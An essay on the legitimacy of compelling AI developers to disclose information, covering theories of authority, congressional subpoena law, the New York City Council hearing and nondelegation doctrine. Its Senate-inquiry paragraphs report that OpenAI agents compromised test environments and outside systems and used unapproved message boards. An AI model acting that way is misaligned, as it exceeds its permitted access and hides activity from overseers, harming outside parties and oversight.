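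The managers may sincerely believe, perhaps correctly, that the regulator's demand will make the world less safe because the results would help criminals if they leaked. They are free to argue for a change in the law like anyone else. But if the legislature has decided that regulators may see such results, the managers can't put their own judgment above everyone else's just because they feel certain. A careful developer that is not subject to the regulator's authority under Raz's theory could therefore still have to obey under Christiano's.

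Critics ask why an equal say should matter more than getting the answer right. Christiano responds that people have a fundamental interest in being able to see that their society treats them as equals. Imposing a disputed theory of justice cannot show them this, because those who reject the theory will see only someone else's opinion being forced on them.

He also limits what a majority can do. A legislature loses its authority when it clearly violates core democratic or liberal rights, even on a small scale. He thinks a law barring one innocent citizen from voting in an election or two would be enough. An order for the results of break-in tests clearly would not violate those rights, but an order for a list of employees who had criticised the government would.

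Only the elected legislature has this authority in its own right. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, democratic theories of this kind treat the executive and the courts as instruments for carrying out democratic decisions and keeping them within limits. Christiano holds that courts with the power to strike down laws are legitimate if they reliably block laws that violate public equality and let the others through. By the same reasoning, the regulator's demand would have authority to the extent that such demands reliably carry out the legislature's decisions.

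*The Reformation of American Administrative Law* (1975), by the legal scholar Richard Stewart, describes a model of government that would make it easy to establish that a demand is legitimate. In this model, an agency is a "transmission belt" that applies the legislature's choices to particular cases and adds none of its own. Courts enforce that limit by checking each decision against the statute.

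Stewart explained that this picture had failed because Congress had passed many statutes that, like the ban on unfair or deceptive practices, were so vague that they left the agency to make the choices itself. Reformers in the 1930s had hoped that expertise would fill such gaps. By the 1970s that hope had faded, because experts have no technical method for weighing one group's interests against another's, and many critics thought that agencies favoured the companies they regulated.

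American courts had responded by letting more of the affected groups take part in agency decisions and challenge them afterwards. Stewart doubted that this would solve the problem, because there was no agreed way to decide who should speak for whom or how much weight each group should get, and well-organised groups were likely to dominate.

Stewart's history makes it harder to justify the regulator's letter with Christiano's theory. The vaguer the statute, the less the demand reflects voters' equal say, and the more the agency needs another source of legitimacy.

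### Power that people can challenge and understand

The political philosopher Philip Pettit would put more weight on what people can do after an official has acted. In *Republicanism* (1997), he argued that a slave with a kind master is still unfree because the master could interfere with him at any time, a condition Pettit calls domination. A government can interfere with people without dominating them if they can force it to respect their interests. Elections help them do this, but voters can't review thousands of individual decisions, so people also need courts, ombudsmen and other ways to contest those decisions.

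In *Contesting the public interest in AI governance*, Cohen and Suzor (2024) apply the idea to AI companies, arguing that the public can challenge these companies only if groups can organise, power is divided among several bodies, and people have independent information. Companies have mostly invited public input through polls and citizens' panels, where the company chooses the questions and can ignore the answers. Anthropic, for instance, recruited 1,000 Americans to propose and vote on rules for Claude.

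The demand for test results could let the regulator dominate the developer, so the developer needs to know its purpose and be able to contest it before paying any penalty. But the developer may also dominate the public, because it can decide without asking them to run a model that might enter their computers. The demand would reduce that power by giving someone outside the company the facts needed to object.

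A demand for information would not help much if the results then stayed in the regulator's files. Cohen and Suzor don't want companies or agencies to control the information that people use to judge them. They suggest publishing audit reports with limited redactions, and giving people rights to request companies' information on public-interest grounds.

The obvious weakness is that contesting a decision takes money. The developer has lawyers, while a hospital whose computers are at risk may not know the tests took place. Cohen and Suzor recognise the problem and favour more ways for groups to bring challenges together. That would help organised groups more than unorganised ones, which is the difficulty Stewart noticed in 1975.

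Lazar (2022), in *Legitimacy, Authority, and Democratic Duties of Explanation*, separates three questions about any use of power: what it is for, how the powerful use it, and who has the right to use it. A good answer to one does not make up for a bad answer to another, so the regulator could have an excellent reason to want the test results but no right to demand them.

Lazar also argues that a reasonably competent citizen must be able to find out whether officials are using their power properly. He imagines a town that secretly picks 100 residents at random to be litter constables and keeps no record. The next day, one of them orders you to pick up some rubbish. The town did choose her, but she can't prove it, so Lazar concludes that the town has failed to give her any authority. Hobbes thought someone dealing with an agent could ask for proof of the agent's commission. Lazar goes further,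 because he thinks officials owe an explanation mainly to the whole political community, which should be able to trace a decision from whoever made it back to the people.

Most of Lazar's paper concerns automated systems that governments and companies use to govern people. He thinks a company governs people when it decides which requests its chatbot will refuse, so it owes the public an explanation of those decisions. This gives regulators a further reason to question developers about released products. The reason is weaker in the test-results case, because a company doesn't yet govern anyone through an unreleased model, so the regulator has to rely mainly on the danger to outsiders.

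Full explanations could be dangerous if they revealed how to carry out a break-in. Lazar requires officials to be able to explain themselves if called on, but often lets them do so by explaining how they make decisions in general instead of explaining each decision. The regulator could therefore publish how it chooses which companies to question and what it does with the answers, while keeping the developer's results secret. The public would then have to rely on a court or a legislative committee to check that the regulator had followed its own rules in this case.

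### Where the accounts agree and where they split

If the regulator's letter did not state the purpose of its demand, each of these theorists would have different grounds to object. On Raz's theory, the regulator judges better than the developer only on some subjects, and the developer could not tell whether this was one of them. On Christiano's theory, nobody could check that the demand served the legislature's decision. On Pettit's, the developer would not know what to contest, and on Estlund's, refusing might no longer be wrong. Majone wanted agencies to have narrow goals so that others could hold them to account.

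They would also have grounds to object if the regulator did not explain its demand or the developer could not challenge it. This agreement is useful because a regulator can meet these conditions without first settling which theory is correct. The agreement has limits, because a confidential explanation to the developer might be enough for a fair court hearing but would not let Lazar's ordinary citizen judge anything.

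The accounts differ over who should control the regulator. Majone's case for independence is strongest when the president's office asks the regulator to drop a demand because the developer's chief executive is a friend of the president. Christiano could also reject that request, since the legislature didn't pass the law to protect the president's friends.

If the president had won election on a promise to investigate AI companies less, an agency of the kind Majone favoured could still carry on as before. Anyone who cares about electoral control would object to that. A follower of Raz would ask whether the president or the agency was the better judge of the danger, and could side with the agency even against a large majority. Under Christiano's theory, whether the agency could legitimately continue depends on how much say the legislature gave the president.

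Independence seems easier to defend for individual demands than for general policy. Whether a particular developer must hand over its results should not depend on whom its executives know. But voters should be able to change how much effort the government puts into investigating AI companies, even if experts think the voters have chosen badly.

### Whether disclosure needs less justification

The regulator could instead have forbidden the developer to release the model until it withstood nearly all of its break-in tests. That would be a substantive rule, because it controls what the developer may do with its product. The order for test results leaves the developer free to release the model the next day, so it seems to need less justification.

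Lazar offers some support for this, since he holds that the standards for how power is used, and by whom, can be very permissive when little is at stake. But he is not discussing disclosure orders there, and he thinks the standards are strictest for the state. A better argument is that regulators need facts before they can justify a rule. If they needed as strong a case to see a model's test results as to block its release, they could rarely build a case for either.

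A developer has to comply with both a search warrant and a regulator's demand for information, but the demand requires more obedience. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguishes a duty to obey an authority from a duty not to interfere with it, which is easier to justify. If inspectors arrive with a warrant and copy the files, the staff only have to stand aside. If the regulator sends a demand, the staff must find the documents, put them together and perhaps swear that nothing is missing.

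Disclosure is also harder to undo than a ban on releasing a model, because a court can lift the ban but can't make officials forget what they have read. If test results describe a working method of attack, a leak could cause the harm the regulator was trying to prevent. A demand is easier to abuse than a general rule, because an official can send it only to a company that has annoyed the government, while a rule applies to that company's rivals too. And if developers expect to hand over every bad result, some may run fewer tests.

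Asking a developer for information burdens it less than banning a release, so the request needs a weaker justification when answering Lazar's question about what the power is for. A modest suspicion, or a routine check on every developer, could justify asking for test results, while a ban should require real evidence of danger. The lighter burden makes much less difference to who may give the order and how. Even a small fine is illegitimate if the person imposing it has no authority to do so, and a developer needs some way to contest a mistaken demand, even if complying would be easy.

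The case for a lower bar also gets weaker as the regulator asks for more. It is strongest for a single set of test results that the regulator keeps confidential and uses only to assess the model. It is much weaker for users' private chats, or for the model's weights, the learned numbers that would let anyone with enough computing power run a copy.

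## How legislatures compel testimony and documents

A legislature's chain of delegation is shorter than an agency's because the members who hold the power to compel information are themselves elected. In Congress, each chamber holds this power and delegates it to committees, which often delegate it to their chairs. The chair signs the subpoena. American courts can examine each step, and may clear a witness who refused to answer if they find a fault in any of them.

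### Where the chamber's power comes from

The US Constitution doesn't mention subpoenas, but the Supreme Court settled in *McGrain v. Daugherty* (1927) that Congress can compel testimony. A Senate committee was investigating why Attorney General Harry Daugherty had failed to prosecute people involved in the Teapot Dome bribery scandal, and it summoned his brother Mally, who ran a bank in Ohio. When Mally didn't appear, the Senate sent an officer to arrest him. The Court upheld the arrest. It reasoned that legislators can't write sensible laws without information and that people often ignore requests for it, so the power to legislate includes a power to compel answers.

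Voters never expressly gave Congress the power to compel testimony and documents, but they implicitly agreed to it by giving Congress the job of making laws, which requires information. Because the power exists to support lawmaking, Congress may use it only for a legislative purpose. It may not use a subpoena to enforce the criminal law, which is a job for prosecutors and courts, or to expose someone merely for the sake of exposure.

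Congress can usually meet this requirement easily. The Senate's resolution in *McGrain* did not mention any planned law, but the Court presumed that the Senate was considering one. In *Eastland v. United States Servicemen's Fund* (1975), the Court added that an inquiry needs no predictable result, since research often produces nothing useful. Judges also will not strike down an inquiry on the ground that members had bad motives. A senator who wants to embarrass OpenAI on television can still run a lawful investigation if it could inform a law.

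In *Trump v. Mazars* (2020), the Supreme Court held 7–2 that judges must apply a stricter test to congressional subpoenas for a president's personal papers. Three House committees had demanded President Trump's financial records from his accounting firm, Mazars, and from two banks. Under the test, judges should consider whether Congress could reasonably get the information elsewhere, whether the subpoena is broader than necessary, how strong the evidence of a legislative purpose is, and how much the demand would burden the president.

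The orders in *Mazars* went to private companies, but the Court applied the stricter test because the information was the president's. It saw the case as a dispute between two branches of government. An order for OpenAI's incident logs would involve no such dispute, so the ordinary test would apply. An order to Nvidia, the chipmaker, for messages between President Trump and its chief executive, Jensen Huang, would be a harder case, because the company could argue that the committee was using it to get the president's information.

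### From the chamber to a committee

A committee has only the authority its chamber gives it. In *United States v. Rumely* (1953), a House committee on lobbying ordered Edward Rumely, who ran a conservative publishing group, to name people who had bought the group's political books in bulk. The House had authorised the committee to study "lobbying activities". The Supreme Court read that phrase as covering direct approaches to Congress, not attempts to influence the public through books, so the committee had no authority to demand the names. The justices chose the narrow reading partly to avoid a free speech question.

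*Gojack v. United States* (1966) extended the idea to subcommittees. John Gojack, a union official, was convicted for refusing to answer a subcommittee of the House Un-American Activities Committee, which investigated suspected communists. The full committee's rules required a majority vote before any major investigation. It had held no such vote on this inquiry and had never properly assigned the work to the subcommittee, so the Court overturned the conviction, even though voters had elected everyone who questioned him.

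The Senate's inquiry into OpenAI would face the same test if it became compulsory. Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican who chairs a subcommittee on disaster management, opened it on 9 September 2026 with a six-page letter about the break-in at Hugging Face, according to MeriTalk's *Hawley Opens OpenAI Probe Over Hugging Face Security Incident* (2026). He asked for answers and documents by 1 October. According to Mother Jones' *Don't be fooled—Congress isn't cracking down on OpenAI* (2026), his 16 questions included why OpenAI had continued testing after it saw signs of trouble and what it had done to keep its agents away from personal information. He also asked the company to disclose every incident since its founding in which its agents had compromised a test environment or an outside system.

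Hawley had good reason to want more than the public accounts. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, had helped produce an outside assessment in August, but the assessment mainly covered the week from 7 to 13 July and did not establish when OpenAI learned what its agents were doing. In a letter quoted in International Business Times' *Concerns About The Dangers Of AI Are Growing* (2026), Hawley claimed that the company knew by May that agents were using unapproved message boards. He also complained that the assessors could not query the internal model involved in 95% of the attack activity. Business Standard's *Senators from both parties question OpenAI on Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI's spokesman responded by pointing to the company's own investigation and published report.

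The letter raised the danger to critical infrastructure, which fits a subcommittee on disaster management reasonably well, but it also asked about every incident in the company's history, which goes well beyond one break-in. If OpenAI resisted a subpoena, a court would compare the questions with what the Senate and the parent committee had authorised the subcommittee to study, and would probably interpret a broad mandate generously.

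A legislative purpose would be easy to find. At a hearing on 30 September, Hawley argued that AI developers should face the same product liability as other manufacturers, which is a proposal for a law. Krishnan (2026) reports in *Senators Press for Liability and Transparency After 'Rogue AI' Incident* that the hearing ended without agreement on what to do next.

### The chair's signature

House rules let a committee issue subpoenas by majority vote or delegate that power to its chair, and most House committees delegate it. The chair can then issue a subpoena without a vote, often after only notifying the senior member of the minority party. Senate committees more often require that member's agreement or a vote. Hawley probably could not have subpoenaed OpenAI alone, but he might easily have found support, since Democrats on his panel also wanted more disclosure.

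Members of the minority party can't issue binding demands for testimony or documents. Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat, led three letters on 10 August, when Republicans controlled the House. *Congress sends OpenAI 23 questions and a 24 August deadline* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that 29 members signed the letter to OpenAI. According to MeriTalk, 23 signed the letter to Anthropic, and 19 signed a letter asking Speaker Mike Johnson to schedule hearings with both companies' chief executives. Johnson had met OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, in June and called the meeting very productive. His spokesman did not respond to questions about the letter.

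On 31 August, a week after the deadline, OpenAI gave the House members some of the logs they wanted. This was more than the law required, but the members could get no more because they had no way to make the company explain what it had left out.

A majority can also use this control to prevent questions from being asked. In November Rick Crawford, the Republican chairman of the House Intelligence Committee, kept his committee out of an interview with Huang. Hendrix and Jackson quote its senior Democrat, Jim Himes, as responding that the committee would pursue the matter "next year and beyond". His party will hold the majority from January, so he could say this with some confidence. House subpoenas lapse when a Congress ends, so the new chairs will have to issue their own. The Senate treats itself as a continuing body, and its subpoenas can remain in force in the next Congress.

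### What the witness must answer

A witness under a valid subpoena has to answer only pertinent questions. John Watkins, a union organiser, told the Un-American Activities Committee about his own past but refused to name people he believed had left the Communist Party. In *Watkins v. United States* (1957), the Supreme Court overturned his conviction for contempt because nobody had explained the subject of the inquiry clearly enough for him to tell which questions were pertinent. A witness who wrongly refuses to answer can go to prison, so he is entitled to that explanation before he decides.

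Chief Justice Earl Warren also objected to how the House had delegated its power to compel testimony. It had given the committee such a vague mandate that members could investigate almost anything, and only two congressmen had used the full power of Congress against Watkins.

Two years later the Court retreated. Lloyd Barenblatt, a former college teacher, had refused to tell the same committee whether he was a communist, and in *Barenblatt v. United States* (1959) the justices upheld his conviction 5–4. They held that the subcommittee had made its subject clear to him, and that the House had clarified the committee's vague mandate by supporting its work for years. The second point is generous to the House, because silence about what it knew the committee was doing is some evidence of approval but gives little guidance to a witness who needs to know at the hearing what the committee may ask.

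A developer should therefore ask the committee to state the subject of its inquiry and explain how a disputed question relates to it. Once the committee has done so, the witness must usually answer, unless another right applies, such as the right against self-incrimination.

### Jensen Huang's interview

The House obtained Huang's testimony in December 2026 without issuing a subpoena. Three Republican chairmen wrote to him on 12 November and gave him until the following evening to confirm in writing that he would attend a closed interview on 1 December, "or a subpoena will be issued", as The Vanguard USA (2026) reports. The Foreign Affairs Committee would have issued it. Lawmakers wanted to know how advanced American AI chips had reached China, and whether Huang's relationship with a Chinese executive had endangered national security. US intelligence suspects the executive of spying for China,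 which China denies.

Huang answered questions under oath for nearly 12 hours, according to WXXI News' *Lawmakers describe 'willful blindness' by Nvidia's Huang about national security* (2026). Gregory Meeks, the senior Democrat on the Foreign Affairs Committee, said afterwards that Huang had acknowledged that some American AI chips were diverted to China, which he had previously denied, but had not specifically said that the chips were Nvidia's. He also told lawmakers that he had received advice from the White House about testifying, and that part of it was to be "thoughtful".

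Three days later the committees released the full transcript of the interview, which runs to 253 pages according to CBS News' *Read the full transcript of Jensen Huang's closed-door interview with House committees*. Outsiders could then check what lawmakers had told reporters. Reporters initially wrote that Huang had admitted deleting messages with President Trump. According to KPBS's *Nvidia's Huang said 'I do not recall' 138 times* (2026), he said in the transcript that he routinely deleted messages but couldn't recall whether he had deleted those with the president.

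A witness who truly can't remember has done nothing wrong, and it is very hard to prove that someone remembers more than he admits. When a witness can't remember, investigators usually turn to documents, but a subpoena can't recover messages that no longer exist. Huang promised to preserve his messages in future.

The two Republican chairmen who ran the interview with Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang said in a statement that they had "serious concerns about his inability to recall basic facts" (CBS News, *House lawmakers release Jensen Huang transcript from interview with Nvidia CEO*). Huang also faced a public hearing of the Senate Banking Committee on 3 December, and Meeks plans more once he becomes chair. The interview was still worth holding because later witnesses and documents may contradict Huang's sworn answers, and he would then have to account for the difference.

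### When a witness refuses

A company that thinks a congressional subpoena is unlawful usually can't sue the committee to stop it. In *Eastland*, a Senate subcommittee subpoenaed a bank for the records of a group that ran antiwar coffeehouses near military bases, and the group sued to block the subpoena. The Court held that the Constitution's Speech or Debate Clause protects members of Congress from suits over legitimate legislative work, and it complained that the litigation had already delayed the inquiry for five years. A company that is itself subpoenaed must normally refuse to comply, then challenge the subpoena when Congress tries to enforce it.

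Congress can try to enforce a subpoena in three ways. The first is its inherent contempt power, which lets a chamber arrest and hold a witness itself, as the Senate did with Mally Daugherty. Neither chamber has detained a witness this way since 1935, and arresting a chief executive would look absurd to many voters. Fines might look better, but in 2024 the House voted down, 204–210, a proposal to fine Attorney General Merrick Garland $10,000 a day.

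Congress can also refer the witness for prosecution under an 1857 law. Conviction brings up to a year in prison but doesn't produce the documents. Steve Bannon and Peter Navarro, two former advisers to President Trump, each served four months for defying the committee that investigated the attack on the Capitol in January 2021. But the Justice Department decides whether to prosecute, and it declined to charge Mark Meadows, Trump's former chief of staff, after the House referred him too. A Democratic House in 2027 would have to send its referrals to President Trump's Justice Department, which would be very unlikely to prosecute someone the White House had been advising.

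The most promising way to compel a technology company is a civil lawsuit asking a judge to order compliance. A 1978 law gives the Senate a clear right to sue private parties, while the House relies on more general law. The Senate used this right against Carl Ferrer, chief executive of the classified advertising site Backpage, after he refused to hand over documents about how the site screened adverts for sex trafficking. A subcommittee subpoenaed him in October 2015, the Senate voted 96–0 in March 2016 to sue, and a judge ordered him to comply that August. The subcommittee held a hearing on the results in January 2017.

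That was quick for such a lawsuit, but it still took 15 months from subpoena to hearing. OpenAI and its rivals released several generations of models in the 15 months before December 2026. A committee asking whether a current model is safe might get its answer after the company has retired that model.

### The New York City hearing

After the summer's incidents, the large AI companies first testified publicly under oath before a city council. Julie Menin, the speaker of the New York City Council, wrote to five companies in mid-September and asked them to attend a hearing on 5 October. According to Stan (2026), in *'These firms owe it to the public'*, Meta agreed, while Google and Anthropic declined. Menin then authorised subpoenas for the other four companies, to be sent on the morning of Monday 28 September. On the Sunday before, OpenAI and Google agreed to appear, and Anthropic agreed late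 that night. SpaceX, which had merged with Elon Musk's AI company xAI, did not reply and received a subpoena.

The council's power is explicit, unlike Congress's. The City Charter, which American Legal Publishing reproduces, lets the council investigate matters relating to the city's affairs or the council's own powers, and lets "any standing or special committee" require sworn testimony and the production of papers. According to City & State's *Why can't the City Council get the NYPD to show up* (2023), the speaker can sign a subpoena, and so can the chair of a standing committee after a majority vote of its members.

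The legislative purpose was clear too. The council was considering a set of AI bills, including one that would ban the sale of AI systems in the city unless a third party had validated them and a person could shut them down. A company might object that state or federal law bars a city from passing such a law, but that would be a reason to strike it down later. A council is surely allowed to investigate before it knows exactly how far it may legislate.

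SpaceX had a better technical argument. The charter lets all 51 members investigate together as a committee of the whole, which is how they met on 5 October, but its sentence about compelling testimony mentions only standing and special committees. A judge might well have rejected the argument, since it would be strange for the full council to have less power than one of its committees.

SpaceX answered the subpoena with a letter saying that it wanted to work with the city but would not attend, as CBS News' *New York City Council holds landmark AI oversight hearing* reports. The other four companies testified. The council then told SpaceX it would ask the New York State Supreme Court, a trial court despite its name, to enforce the subpoena. The company requested a meeting and agreed to testify, according to Swissinfo's *SpaceX testifica ante el Concejo Municipal de Nueva York*. Its senior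 director of global government affairs appeared by video before the council's standing committee on technology on 16 October, without a judge having to decide the matter.

Menin called the testimony unsatisfactory and not credible. Swissinfo's *Nueva York considera «inaceptables» las explicaciones de SpaceX* reports that she complained the witness had avoided discussing the dismissal of Devin Kim, an early employee who gave evidence against the company. Lawmakers who want to know how engineers test a model should name the witness they want, because a company that chooses its own witness will often send someone whose job is talking to governments.

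The council had hardly ever used this power. In January, Kelner wrote in *New York City Council poised to reinvigorate investigative authorities and issue subpoenas* (2026) that Menin intended to subpoena private parties for the first time. In August, City & State's *Where are the subpoenas Julie Menin touted?* (2026) explained that one reason for restraint is that losing in court could weaken every later threat. An adviser at a watchdog group told the magazine that a threat can be more useful than the subpoena itself.

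That's good tactics, but if the companies always give in and the council never has to sue, the public never learns whether the orders were lawful. Four of the five companies probably attended because refusing would have looked bad, and they would have had the same reason to attend if the council had no power to compel them.

### Committees of the House of Commons

Britain's House of Commons relies even more heavily on bad publicity. Its standing orders let select committees "send for persons, papers and records", so it delegates this power to its committees as clearly as Congress does. In 2011 a committee asked Rupert Murdoch and his son James to answer questions about phone hacking at one of their newspapers. They declined to appear on the date it wanted, but changed their minds within hours of receiving a formal summons.

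A House of Commons committee struggles to compel a witness who doesn't mind the publicity, because it can't punish anyone itself and must ask the whole House to act. The House last fined someone in 1666 and last imprisoned someone who wasn't a member in 1880, and lawyers doubt that it could do either today. In April 2019 it formally admonished Dominic Cummings, who had directed the Vote Leave campaign, for refusing to give evidence to a committee's inquiry into disinformation, but he became the prime minister's chief adviser less than four months later.

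The same inquiry was more successful at obtaining documents. Mark Zuckerberg, Facebook's chief executive, repeatedly declined to attend, and Parliament could not compel him while he was outside the country. But in November 2018 the head of a small American software company that was suing Facebook visited London with internal Facebook documents on his laptop. A parliamentary official went to his hotel with an order to hand them over. The executive complied after being warned of fines and prison, and the committee published many of the documents. The nervous visitor had given in to a threat that had not been carried out for more than a century and that a famous campaigner could ignore. This is a bad way to distribute obligations, because people with the best lawyers know the threat is unlikely to be carried out.

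In 2021 the Commons Committee of Privileges proposed making it a crime to ignore a summons without a reasonable excuse. Courts would decide who had broken the law. This would help with developers that have staff in Britain, such as London-based Google DeepMind, but would do little about an executive who stays in San Francisco.

### Whether one chair can speak for a chamber

A House committee chair who signs a subpoena alone gives an order on behalf of the whole country, but was elected by only one of 435 districts, each with about 760,000 residents. Brian Mast, who would have signed a subpoena to Huang as chairman of the Foreign Affairs Committee, faces election only in one Florida district.

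The usual reply is that the chair signs as an agent of the House. Members from every district vote on the House's rules at the start of each Congress, and those rules let committees delegate the power to their chairs through their own rules. For example, Meeks represented the same part of Queens before and after the November election, and he wants to ask Huang much the same questions. He will gain the power to compel answers in January because the House will have a new majority. If his power came from his district, he would have had it all along.

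The reply shows who authorised the chair, but it does less to show that the House controls him. Members adopt the rules before anyone knows which companies the chairs will investigate, and usually on a party-line vote. Nobody outside the committee needs to agree that Huang, rather than the head of another company, should be questioned under oath for 12 hours. The majority that adopted the rules may also have won fewer votes at the election than the minority. The parties effectively choose the chairs, and the full House then approves them as a formality. Most chairs of Commons select committees have a stronger personal mandate, because since 2010 all MPs have elected them by secret ballot.

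A chair's power to issue subpoenas alone is easier to defend because the chair can't enforce them alone. A contempt citation needs a vote of the full House, where members from every district can refuse to support the chair. A developer that believes a chair is pursuing a private grudge can hold out for that vote. This protection is limited, since many companies will comply with a bad subpoena to avoid the fight. It would help if chairs had to notify every committee member several days before issuing a subpoena and hold a committee vote whenever a third of the members asked for one. This would delay a subpoena with majority support by only a few days, and it would let a majority that opposed the subpoena stop it before it reached the company.

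### Whether the minority should be able to summon anyone

The 29 Democrats who signed the August letter to OpenAI represented about 22 million people, more than twice the population of New York City, but they received a late and partial set of logs. The city council obtained sworn testimony because Menin, unlike the signers, led a majority in her chamber.

Legislative minorities in the United States already have some small rights. House rules let a committee's minority members call their own witnesses for at least one day of a hearing, but only if the majority holds one, and the witnesses don't have to come. A 1928 law lets seven members of the House Oversight Committee request information from federal agencies, but not from companies. New York's General City Law appears to go furthest. According to the New York State Senate's *Summoning witnesses* (2014), it lets the chairman "or any other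 member" of a city committee subpoena witnesses, although it is doubtful that a New York City council member could rely on this against the city's own charter and rules.

Germany gives parliamentary minorities much more power. Under Article 44 of the Basic Law, the Bundestag must set up a committee of inquiry if a quarter of its members demand one, and a quarter of that committee's members can generally insist on hearing a particular witness or obtaining a particular document. The rationale is that the majority keeps the government in office and so has little desire to investigate it.

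This reasoning also applies to AI developers when the majority is close to them or to a president who favours them. Letting the minority obtain information, unlike letting it pass its own laws, would not override the choice that most voters made. If the minority obtains OpenAI's logs, the majority remains free to read them and do nothing.

But every extra person who can issue subpoenas adds to the burden on companies, and some members would use the power to punish firms they dislike or to attract attention. The Un-American Activities Committee did great harm with majority backing, and a small faction with the same power and less to lose could do more. There is also a democratic objection, because voters who give one party control of the House presumably want that party to decide what the House investigates. Members who each have an equal vote can still be outvoted.

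A narrow power would avoid most of these problems. For example, a third of a committee's members might be able to demand existing documents about one specified incident, a few times in each Congress, on a subject already within the committee's mandate. They could not summon executives, because public questioning of executives offers the greatest temptation to grandstand. The power would have to include a right to ask a court for enforcement, because a minority that needed a contempt vote from the majority would again be limited to making requests. A judge could also narrow a demand that went beyond the incident.

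Casar's group could have used such a power to get the Hugging Face logs in August. Republicans will be able to judge the idea as potential users of the power once they are in the minority.

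## How a statute passes the power to an agency

A chamber of Congress can compel testimony without a statute because it needs information to make laws, but an agency can demand a developer's records only if a statute authorises it to. The agency's authority therefore depends on what Congress may delegate and on what the legislators who passed the statute agreed to.

### What Congress may hand over

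The US Constitution gives all federal lawmaking power to Congress. Under the nondelegation doctrine, Congress can't hand that power to anyone else, but it can let an agency decide how to carry out a law. The Supreme Court set the test for telling the two apart in *J.W. Hampton, Jr. & Co. v. United States* (1928). An importer challenged a law that let the president adjust tariffs to offset differences in production costs between the United States and other countries. The Court upheld the law because Congress had given the president an "intelligible principle" to follow.

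Judges who apply this test ask whether Congress made clear what policy the agency must pursue and where its authority ends. They expect more guidance when a power affects the whole economy than when it concerns a technical detail. The guidance should also be clear enough for courts and the public to tell whether the agency has obeyed it.

The Supreme Court has struck down only two laws for delegating too much power, both in 1935, as the Harvard Law Review's comment *FCC v. Consumers' Research* (2025) notes. One let the president ban shipments of oil produced above state quotas but gave him no criterion for deciding when to do so. The other let him approve "codes of fair competition" that businesses had written for themselves.

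After *Gundy v. United States* (2019), the Supreme Court seemed likely to adopt a stricter test. Congress had required sex offenders to register and let the attorney general decide how far the requirement applied to people convicted before the law passed. The Court upheld this delegation, but Justice Neil Gorsuch dissented, joined by Chief Justice Roberts and Justice Thomas. Gorsuch would let Congress delegate in only three ways. It could set the policy and let an agency fill in the details, make a rule's application depend on facts the executive finds, or give officials work that isn't legislative.

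In *FCC v. Consumers’ Research* (2025), six Supreme Court justices, including Roberts, kept the old test rather than adopting the stricter one. The case concerned a fund that subsidises phone and internet service for poor and rural customers, schools, libraries and rural hospitals. Congress makes phone companies pay into the fund and lets the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) decide how much. The challengers argued that Congress had to set a numerical limit.

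Justice Elena Kagan answered for the majority that the statute already contained a limit. The payments had to be "sufficient" for the subsidies, so the FCC could not collect more than the subsidies required. A numerical limit might be much worse. If Congress had allowed the FCC to collect up to $5 trillion, the law would have passed the challengers' test but left the agency almost unrestrained. Similarly, a law that capped every information demand at a million pages would restrain an agency less than one that confined demands to evidence of a particular offence.

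The FCC also relied on a private company to estimate what the fund needed. The Court accepted this because the FCC appoints the company's board, approves its budget and can change its figures. The lower court had complained that two delegations in a row hid who was responsible for the size of the payments. Kagan replied that each delegation was lawful and that combining them did not make them unlawful. That is convincing as law, but it doesn't help voters see who is responsible.

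Justice Brett Kavanaugh left open in that case whether he would have approved the same delegation to an agency independent of the president, SCOTUSblog reports. A year later, *Trump v. Slaughter* ended the FTC's independence, which should reassure him. Gorsuch, however, suggested that courts might now have to reconsider broad delegations because the president can direct how agencies use them, according to *Supreme Court Overrules Humphrey’s Executor but Preserves the Fed’s Independence*, a summary by the law firm Paul, Weiss.

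### Whether gathering facts is lawmaking

The nondelegation doctrine limits only the transfer of lawmaking power. If collecting information isn't lawmaking, Congress could let an agency demand almost any information without breaching the doctrine.

The usual starting point is *ICC v. Brimson* (1894). The Interstate Commerce Commission, which regulated railways, was investigating whether some small lines near Chicago were being used to give illegal discounts to a steel company. W.G. Brimson, who managed the lines, refused to answer questions about who owned their shares. The Supreme Court held that because Congress could regulate railways that crossed state lines, it could also appoint a commission to investigate them and authorize courts to make witnesses answer. The commission itself could not fine or imprison anyone, which is why the FTC still has to ask a judge to enforce its demands.

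*Brimson* supports delegation less strongly than its reputation suggests, because the justices mostly disagreed about whether courts could properly help a commission with its inquiries, rather than about whether Congress had delegated a legislative power.

There is still a good argument that Congress had not given the agency power to make law. Someone who answers a question about share ownership can run the railway the next day under the same rules as before. The Supreme Court came close to this view in *Slaughter*. It treated the FTC's investigations of whether businesses are obeying the law as executive work, and repeated an older remark that some powers of "an investigative and informative nature" may merely help Congress to legislate.

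Even Gorsuch's stricter approach leaves room for executive fact-finding, but the category is narrow. His model was an 1810 law that would revive trade restrictions against Britain or France if the president found that only the other country had stopped interfering with American shipping. Congress wrote the rule, and the president only had to find the fact that triggered it. When the FTC asks what happened in OpenAI's tests, it also has to decide which facts would make the company's conduct "unfair". The FTC's demand for information fits better in Gorsuch's separate category of work that was never legislative, if it fits his scheme at all.

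The opposing argument is that an order to disclose creates a new legal duty, because a developer must then hand over test logs it could lawfully have kept private. Justice Oliver Wendell Holmes took this argument seriously in *Harriman v. ICC* (1908), after the railway magnate E.H. Harriman refused to explain some of his share dealings. The commission claimed it could question anyone about anything that might help it recommend new laws. Holmes read the statute more narrowly and remarked that a delegation as unlimited as the commission wanted would raise the constitutional problem in its most acute form.

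Each argument is right about a different kind of order. A demand for one company's records is close to the work of Locke's magistrates, while a duty on every developer to report is a general rule, even if it concerns only paperwork. Under the intelligible-principle test, Congress could still authorise an agency to write such a rule. But voters' representatives have decided very little if an official has chosen which companies must report, what they must report and how often.

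### Questions too big for vague words

Judges have limited agencies more often by reading their statutes narrowly than by striking them down. Under the major questions doctrine, an agency that claims power over a matter of vast economic or political importance must show that Congress clearly gave it that power. In *West Virginia v. EPA* (2022), the Supreme Court held that an old provision of the Clean Air Act did not let the Environmental Protection Agency push electricity generation away from coal. In *Biden v. Nebraska* (2023), it rejected a plan to cancel student debt. In *Learning Resources v. Trump* (February 2026), it ruled 6–3 that a 1977 emergency powers law did not let the president impose tariffs. Chief Justice Roberts relied on the doctrine in that case, but some of the justices who agreed with the result did not.

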